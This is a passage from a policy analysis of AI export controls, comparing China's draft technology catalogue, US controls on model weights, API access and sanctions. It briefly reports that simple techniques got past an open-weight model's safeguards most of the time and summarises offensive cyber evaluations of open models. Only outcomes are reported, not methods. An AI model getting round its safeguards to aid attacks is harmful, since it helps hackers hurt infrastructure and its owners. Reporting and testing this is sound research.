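| Agents that make fast decisions | All of: 20-step decisions or 10 agents at once; a response within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least 10 units; better results than 90% of humans on standard game tests | Restricted |
| Agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | The performance levels for restricted agents | Prohibited |
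| Chip design | Manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres or finer, advanced packaging and related techniques | Restricted |
| Computing clusters | More than 10,000 accelerators | Restricted |

China's draft would also prohibit the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict the export of AI technology that helps people find software weaknesses.

The figure of 10^26 operations is the one BIS chose in 2025. Under the top-ten test, a model could become exportable simply because rivals had overtaken it. Rong lists three models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. Of these, only ERNIE 5.0 is wholly closed, so the public-domain exemption does not cover it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the size threshold but in the top ten, and its weights are already public. These classifications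 are Rong's, as the ministry has not named any models.

A ministry spokesperson said that, under the draft, whether selling a model abroad counts as an export would depend on whether restricted technology moves out of China (CCTV News, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would therefore be an export, but offering it through an API, app, website or online software service would not. Providing a lightweight version that runs on the user's own device would not be an export either, although it would put a copy of that version abroad.

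Some exports of copies would get an automatic licence, which the spokesperson said would be issued almost as soon as the company applied. A Chinese developer could get one to put a restricted model on its own cloud servers in Singapore, but would generally need an ordinary licence to install the same model on a Singaporean bank's machines. New open-source releases would also qualify for automatic licences. According to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), models that are already open are outside the controls. Automatic licences are easy to get, but the ministry would learn from the applications what companies are about to publish, and officials could later tighten the procedure.

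The spokesperson's assurance about APIs covers models in the restricted class. The draft would prohibit exporting models trained on core data, China's most sensitive category of data. The assurance does not mention these models, so it is unclear whether foreigners could use them through an API.

### Registration before the final list

The announcement's registration requirement took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with the ministry before they export any listed technology, and must also register exports already under way. They have to decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

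The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases by notice. On the form, the company states who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) cites Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, who points out that the duty goes beyond ordinary technology transfers and could affect investments and company takeovers.

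Registration does not seem to have delayed the first companies to try it. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) reported on 23 October, a week after the announcement, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open-source release and overseas licensing. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its registration covered some models it had not yet released, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX* (2026). Both companies are known for publishing weights, so their experience is weak evidence of how the ministry would treat a company that wanted to sell a closed model's weights to a foreign buyer.

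The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. No final catalogue appears to have followed by early December.

### Why leave the API open?

Officials mainly give safety reasons for the AI controls. The ministry's spokesperson warned that terrorists or other hostile groups could use AI-generated malicious code against critical infrastructure, defence or government systems. The spokesperson also called the revision routine, said it was not aimed at any country, and compared it with controls elsewhere.

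Chinese analysts put more weight on keeping valuable technology at home. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), they argue that China used to rely on imported technology but now exports it too, and needs to keep its core technologies from leaking. Rong adds that the export control list gives China something to bargain with in international talks on AI.

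Rong traces the policy partly to Manus, a Chinese start-up that made a popular AI agent. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, the American company Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. China ordered the parties to cancel the deal in April 2026, and Manus said in August that it was independent again. Under Announcement No. 48, a company must register before a foreigner takes control of listed technology in China, so officials would learn of such a sale in advance.

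The wish to keep technology at home explains more of the draft than concern about safety does. A design for a 14-nanometre chip is valuable but not especially dangerous. If the ministry were mainly worried about misuse, it would also have reason to restrict APIs, since a foreign criminal can ask a hosted model for help with an attack. Officials could answer that the company hosting the model can watch for such requests, but the draft does not require it to.

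The spokesperson also said that the controls would not cover products made with the listed technologies. For example, Rong says companies could still sell finished chips abroad, even though they could not freely sell the designs. The ministry seems to regard an API in the same way, as a way to sell a model's output without selling the model. Token Runner quotes a Reuters assessment that this could let developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while the government gains more oversight.

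An open API therefore fits China's aims better than it fitted American aims in controlling model weights. BIS wanted to keep a capability from rivals, but API access already gave every foreign customer some of it. If China mainly wants to keep its companies and their methods at home, foreign API customers do little to undermine that aim and bring in money. The exception is a customer who distils the model, which the API exemption does not prevent.

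The lenient treatment of open-source releases is harder to reconcile with this aim, because a company that publishes its weights gives them to everyone. The ministry says it wants to support open-source development and international cooperation. It may also expect China to gain influence if foreigners build on Chinese models, and value that influence more than keeping the weights secret.

### Sanctions on named customers

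Sanctions law can prohibit a service whether or not it counts as an export. When the US Treasury blocks a foreign company, Americans generally may not supply it with goods or services or take its money. Selling it API access would therefore be illegal even if no controlled technology left the server. BIS's Entity List, by contrast, restricts exports, so a company on that list can generally still use a hosted model, at least as long as BIS follows its existing opinions on cloud computing.

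The Treasury's rules can also reach subsidiaries that multiplying ownership shares would miss. They treat a company as blocked if blocked parties own at least half of it, and apply that test at each level. Suppose the Treasury blocked a Shenzhen company that owned 60 per cent of a holding company, which owned 80 per cent of a firm in Singapore. The holding company and the Singapore firm would both be blocked too, although multiplying the shares gives the Shenzhen company only 48 per cent of the firm. The provider would still have to discover the connection, and an anonymous reseller could buy access on the firm's behalf.

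Sanctions are narrower than an export control because the Treasury has to name each target, except where it already sanctions a whole country such as Iran. But they affect much more than AI. Blocking Alibaba over distillation, for example, would disrupt its online shopping business and everyone who trades through it. Legion LegalTech's argument that a model's answers are protected "informational materials" is a possible legal defence, and would be more directly relevant to sanctions than it was to an export order.

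In October, three months after Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, China's commerce ministry said it firmly opposed US sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Status | What it restricts | Whom it binds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US encryption rules of 1996 | Mostly relaxed in January 2000 | Copies of encryption products, and help for foreign developers | Exporters and Americans who give such help | Use of a program that stays on an American server |
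| US control on weights (ECCN 4E091) | Never enforced; rescinded in November 2026 | Copies of the most advanced closed weights | Companies holding the weights | APIs and open-weight models |
| Commerce's letter to Anthropic | Lifted in June 2026 after 18 days | In practice, any foreigner's use of two models | Anthropic | Every other model |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House; in a Senate committee in June 2026 | Remote use of items that Commerce considers a serious risk | Foreign users and their providers | Everything, until Commerce uses the power |
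| BIS rule on rented chips | In force since 19 November 2026 | Chips for data centres that supply significant computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries | Chip exporters and data centres abroad | Data centres in the United States, recommender systems and probably APIs |
| China's Announcement No. 48 | Draft, with registration already compulsory | Copies of advanced models and the know-how behind agents, chips and clusters | Companies exporting technology from China | Websites, apps, APIs and technology already public |
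| US sanctions | In force against named parties and some countries | Nearly all dealings, including services | Americans | Customers whom the Treasury has not blocked |

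## What does a weight control achieve while remote access stays open?

The value of a weight control when the API stays open depends on what the government wants from it. BIS wrote its 2025 control mainly to deny rivals a capability, the purpose an open API undermines most. A government might also want to keep foreign use where someone can monitor it, to keep the power to cut users off, to stop them altering the model, or to keep computing and revenue at home.

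### Denying the capability

A foreign engineer who wants Claude to find bugs in her program can submit the program through the API. She doesn't need the weights, so a weight control doesn't stop her. The control denies foreigners only what the provider's safeguards block, such as working attack code, and only if they can't get past those safeguards.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview suggests what withholding a model can achieve. The company announced the model in April 2026 as the first that could build sophisticated cyberattack code from start to finish on its own, and let only selected defenders use it. These defenders found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software, according to the Anthropic publication *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). About five months after the announcement, anyone could download a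 model with similar abilities, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.AI. The defenders got this head start because Anthropic had restricted the service as well as the weights. If the API had been open to everyone, the head start would have depended on Anthropic's filters. Anthropic restricted both by choice, since BIS was not enforcing its control on weights.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats such a delay as time for defenders to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models from 2026 with earlier closed models and puts the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

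Export controls on encryption were better at denying foreigners use of the technology than weight controls are while remote access stays open, at least for ordinary users. A foreigner without a copy of an encryption product had no good way to get its protection.

### Keeping use where someone can monitor it

A weight control suits this purpose much better, and keeping the API open helps. Foreigners who can use a good hosted model have less reason to look for a copy of the weights, and the provider can watch for misuse, as Anthropic did when it caught the espionage campaign of 2025. AISI points out that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model.

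Gomes argues that restrictions can have the opposite effect, because users who lose a supervised service move to places where nobody supervises them. His evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and the spread of free programs that run smaller models on home computers. The smuggling shows that people evade chip controls, and people may use the home programs because they are convenient. Neither shows that a weight control drives people away from a hosted service. The argument is much stronger against restricting access, because that takes the supervised service away.

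The encryption rules had a similar purpose, but 40-bit keys and the Lotus arrangement let US agencies read foreigners' messages without asking the software company. With a hosted model, the company sees the prompts first, and the government has to rely on the company to report them or use a legal power to demand them.

### Watching users and cutting them off

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described two ways to exploit a position like this in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They studied international networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch the people who use it, which they called the "panopticon effect", or shut people out, the "chokepoint effect".

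One of their main examples was SWIFT, the Belgian organisation that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under European sanctions and American pressure, SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks.

A hosted American model is also a hub, and the US government has authority over the company that runs it. As long as that company controls every working copy, the government can potentially use both powers. It used the second, the power to cut users off, in June 2026, when its order led Anthropic to withdraw two models. The order would not have cut off a buyer with an independent copy. A weight control therefore supports this power, but only if the API is open, because users must have access before the government can take it away.

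The power to monitor users and the power to cut them off conflict in practice. A provider learns nothing more from users it has cut off, and others may leave before they are cut off too. A government that mainly values monitoring should therefore rarely cut anyone off.

Under the encryption rules, the US government could often read what foreigners sent with a weak product, but it had almost no power to stop the product from working. The special bank certificates were the exception, since VeriSign could revoke them.

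The comparison with SWIFT makes the American position in AI look stronger than it is. A bank gains little from joining a rival payment network until other banks join too, whereas a company can switch AI models on its own, often within days if its software sends requests in a common format.

### Preventing modification

The open API does little to undermine this purpose, because remote users can alter a model only through a fine-tuning service that the provider controls.

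The protection covers only models whose weights stay closed. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, and the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was testing a competitor's model, so its comparison deserves some caution. But an attacker who can download GLM-5.3 doesn't need to modify Claude unless he needs Claude's extra ability.

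In the 1990s the US government worried that foreigners would modify weak encryption products to strengthen them. Microsoft's signing requirement for Windows NT guarded against this, but Fortify strengthened Netscape's export browser.

### Keeping computing and revenue at home

A foreign customer who can't buy a copy of the weights has to keep paying for the service, so earning this revenue depends on the API staying open. A weight control adds little to the revenue, though, because developers already prefer selling subscriptions to selling their best weights. It might do more to increase domestic computing. If sending weights abroad requires a licence or an expensive secure site, a company has a reason to serve foreign customers from Virginia, which keeps the jobs and tax revenue there.

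American software firms earned their money by selling copies, so when the encryption rules restricted copies, they also restricted sales. This was a large part of the industry's case against the rules. AI companies would have much less reason to make the same complaint about a weight control that left their APIs open.

### Four foreign users under three regimes

The table applies this to four kinds of user. Its entries are inferences that nobody has measured. They are based on the assumptions that American developers keep their best weights closed by default and that everyone can download open-weight models under all three regimes.

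| Foreign user | No control | Control on weights only | Control on weights and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firm | Uses the API | Uses the API | Needs permission, or changes to an open-weight model |
| Rival developer | Distils through the API; might buy weights from a willing seller | Distils through the API; cannot lawfully buy weights | Distils less, through false accounts and resellers |
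| State hacking group | Uses false accounts, stolen weights or an open-weight model | The same, though weights stored abroad may be harder to steal | Relies more on open-weight models, which nobody monitors |
| Military on a closed network | Installs a copy if a developer agrees | Needs a licence for the copy | Needs a licence for the copy |

A control on weights would change nothing for, say, a Brazilian insurer that uses a model to read claims. The insurer has no accelerators and no developer has offered it the weights, so it already uses the API. A control on access could end that service overnight, even though the insurer poses no danger. It would then have to wait for permission or switch to a weaker model.

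If the provider forbids distillation, the rival developer already has to evade detection to do it. Without a weight control, it might also be able to buy weights from a willing American company, perhaps one short of money. A weight control prevents that sale but leaves the provider to prevent distillation itself. If the government also restricted access, distillation would break the law as well as the provider's terms, and resellers within reach of American prosecutors would run a greater risk. The developer would get fewer answers from the provider's model, but it could still learn from open-weight models.

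A hacking group that works for a foreign state ignores the law whatever the export rules are. Without a weight control, it can open false accounts, steal weights or download an open-weight model. A weight control would affect the group only through its security conditions, which could make weights harder to steal from a data centre abroad. Stricter rules on access would make false accounts more expensive, but they would also give the group more reason to run an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 on its own machines, where no provider could detect its attacks and warn the victims.

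A military can't use the API for secret work on a closed network. Without a weight control, it can install its own copy of the model whenever a developer is willing to supply one. A weight control lets the US government veto that sale. Washington would probably approve a sale to Britain and refuse one to China, though American developers would be unlikely to sell to China anyway. The veto matters most for countries in between, such as India or Saudi Arabia. Restricting remote access as well would have no effect on the closed network, though the same military might lose the service it uses for ordinary office work.

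A weight control by itself therefore affects militaries most, because a military needs its own copy of the weights, just as the engineer in Stockholm needed her own encryption program.

A government could also choose a policy between those in the last two columns. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) proposes combining controls on computing power with rules on who may query a model, what they may ask and how much. Such rules could limit a customer who sends hundreds of thousands of requests a day without restricting the insurer. Chatham House warns that if each country makes its own rules, people will exploit the gaps between them. A provider would also have to recognise when thousands of accounts belong to one customer.

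### Is the control redundant?

An export control on a closed model's weights seems to add little. The weights are among the developer's most valuable possessions, so it already has every reason to keep them secret. Thieves would ignore a licence requirement, and stealing trade secrets for a foreign government is already a serious crime in the United States, so the control seems only to add another charge. This objection would be close to decisive if the only danger were that a developer might hand its best model to a Chinese rival.

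But developers often have commercial reasons to move weights abroad without publishing or selling them. Users get faster responses from a nearby data centre, and some customers, especially banks and public bodies, want their data to stay in their own country. To run a model in a Frankfurt data centre, for example, a developer must have a copy of its weights there.

American companies have been running AI models on servers abroad for years. Microsoft has run OpenAI's models in European data centres, including in France and Sweden, since 2023, and Amazon serves Claude from Frankfurt and Tokyo. When Google released Gemini for customers' own premises in August 2025, it named the Japanese telecommunications company KDDI and three technology agencies of the Singaporean government among the customers. A month later, SAP and OpenAI announced a service for German public bodies that would run in Germany.

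In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The next month Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that a later phase of the partnership could involve transferring model weights, though he gave no firm timetable.

For models above the threshold, the 2025 control would have treated these cases differently from one another. Microsoft could have kept weights in its own French data centre without an individual licence if the site met the security conditions, and KDDI, headquartered in Japan, could have held them on the same terms. G42 would have needed a licence, which BIS would have refused by default. The same would have applied to the Singaporean agencies if BIS had regarded them as the recipients, although Google could have argued that it still controlled the weights inside its own locked hardware.

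So the control would not have been redundant. It would have given BIS a say in which foreign organisations could hold weights, and it would have set minimum security for American companies' own sites abroad. The security conditions also partly address the point that thieves ignore licences, because they require the data centre's owner to hire guards and limit network connections. A company competing on price might otherwise do less.

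The objection still applies to a developer that serves the whole world from American servers, and to open-weight models, which the 2025 control exempted. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can help only at the right chokepoints. The transfer of closed weights to a foreign data centre is a plausible one, because the weights have not yet left the country and a known company is asking to send them.

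### Satellite navigation

Foreigners who depend on an American service may build their own, as Europe did with satellite navigation. The US military runs GPS and used to deliberately degrade the civilian signal, so that a receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. In 1999 the European Commission proposed a separate system, Galileo, partly because Europe had no say over GPS and could lose access to it in a crisis. The United States stopped degrading the signal in May 2000, but Europe went ahead with Galileo.

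Galileo did not offer its first services until December 2016. China completed its own global system, BeiDou, in 2020. Most modern phones use several systems at once, so people still use GPS, but Europe and China no longer depend on it. The systems also back each other up. When Galileo failed for about six days in July 2019, phones relied on the others.

The United States would lose more if foreigners stopped using its AI models than if they stopped using GPS. GPS satellites only broadcast, so the US government could never see who was using them. When a company stops using a hosted model, the provider no longer receives its prompts or subscription fees.

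Graylin and Rosenwasser think the June 2026 shutdown has already started such a move. The day after it, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model companies could run on their own hardware in any country. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as free of "the risk of export controls". Large models take a long time to train, so the order can have changed little beyond the timing and the advertising. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report a rise in the use of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Their share of traffic rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 61 per cent among the top models in 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser were writing less than three weeks after the order, so most of that rise must have had other causes, such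 as price.

An open API reduces the pressure to find a substitute for American models but doesn't remove it. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that no country can suddenly ban the use of an open model. A foreign government that wants that assurance can't get it from an API, however reliable the service has been, and a weight control prevents it from buying a copy of an American model's weights instead.

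Few governments could build a substitute from scratch. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for the most advanced models, and the cost of training the best ones grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Most countries would have to download a model, usually a Chinese one. Downloading is far quicker than launching satellites, so American AI companies lack the delay that protected GPS for 17 years.

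### How good is the substitute?

In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the cyberattack abilities of Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. They gave it 41 recent weaknesses in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome and asked it to develop attacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until then. It never ran code of its choice on the target, which the best closed models did in 20 of the 41 cases on average. The agencies also tested it in a simulated company network, where a complete attack had 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished six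 and seven times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders. The testers had also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models than the testers did. By October GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on the research group Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. It scored 160 against 171 for the closed leaders, which was roughly the level of the best closed models six to seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

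The remaining gap seems to be mostly in long operations. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 could solve tasks in a set on which every public model had scored zero at the end of 2025. The best closed models were still much better at recovering from setbacks and turning partial progress into a completed attack. Lower prices may make up for some of this gap. In AISI's tests of the earlier models, one attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can afford many failures might therefore choose a weaker model.

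Moonshot has since replaced Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the new model's training data before publishing the weights. Moonshot says this reduced the model's hacking skills.

For general work, the open-weight substitutes are closer to closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a public closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177. These figures leave out unreleased models, so the true lead may be longer.

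A foreign company that lost access to the best American models that day could therefore have downloaded one about as good as those it had been using in early September, if it could pay for the machines to run it. A government would have gained little leverage over that company by threatening to cut it off.
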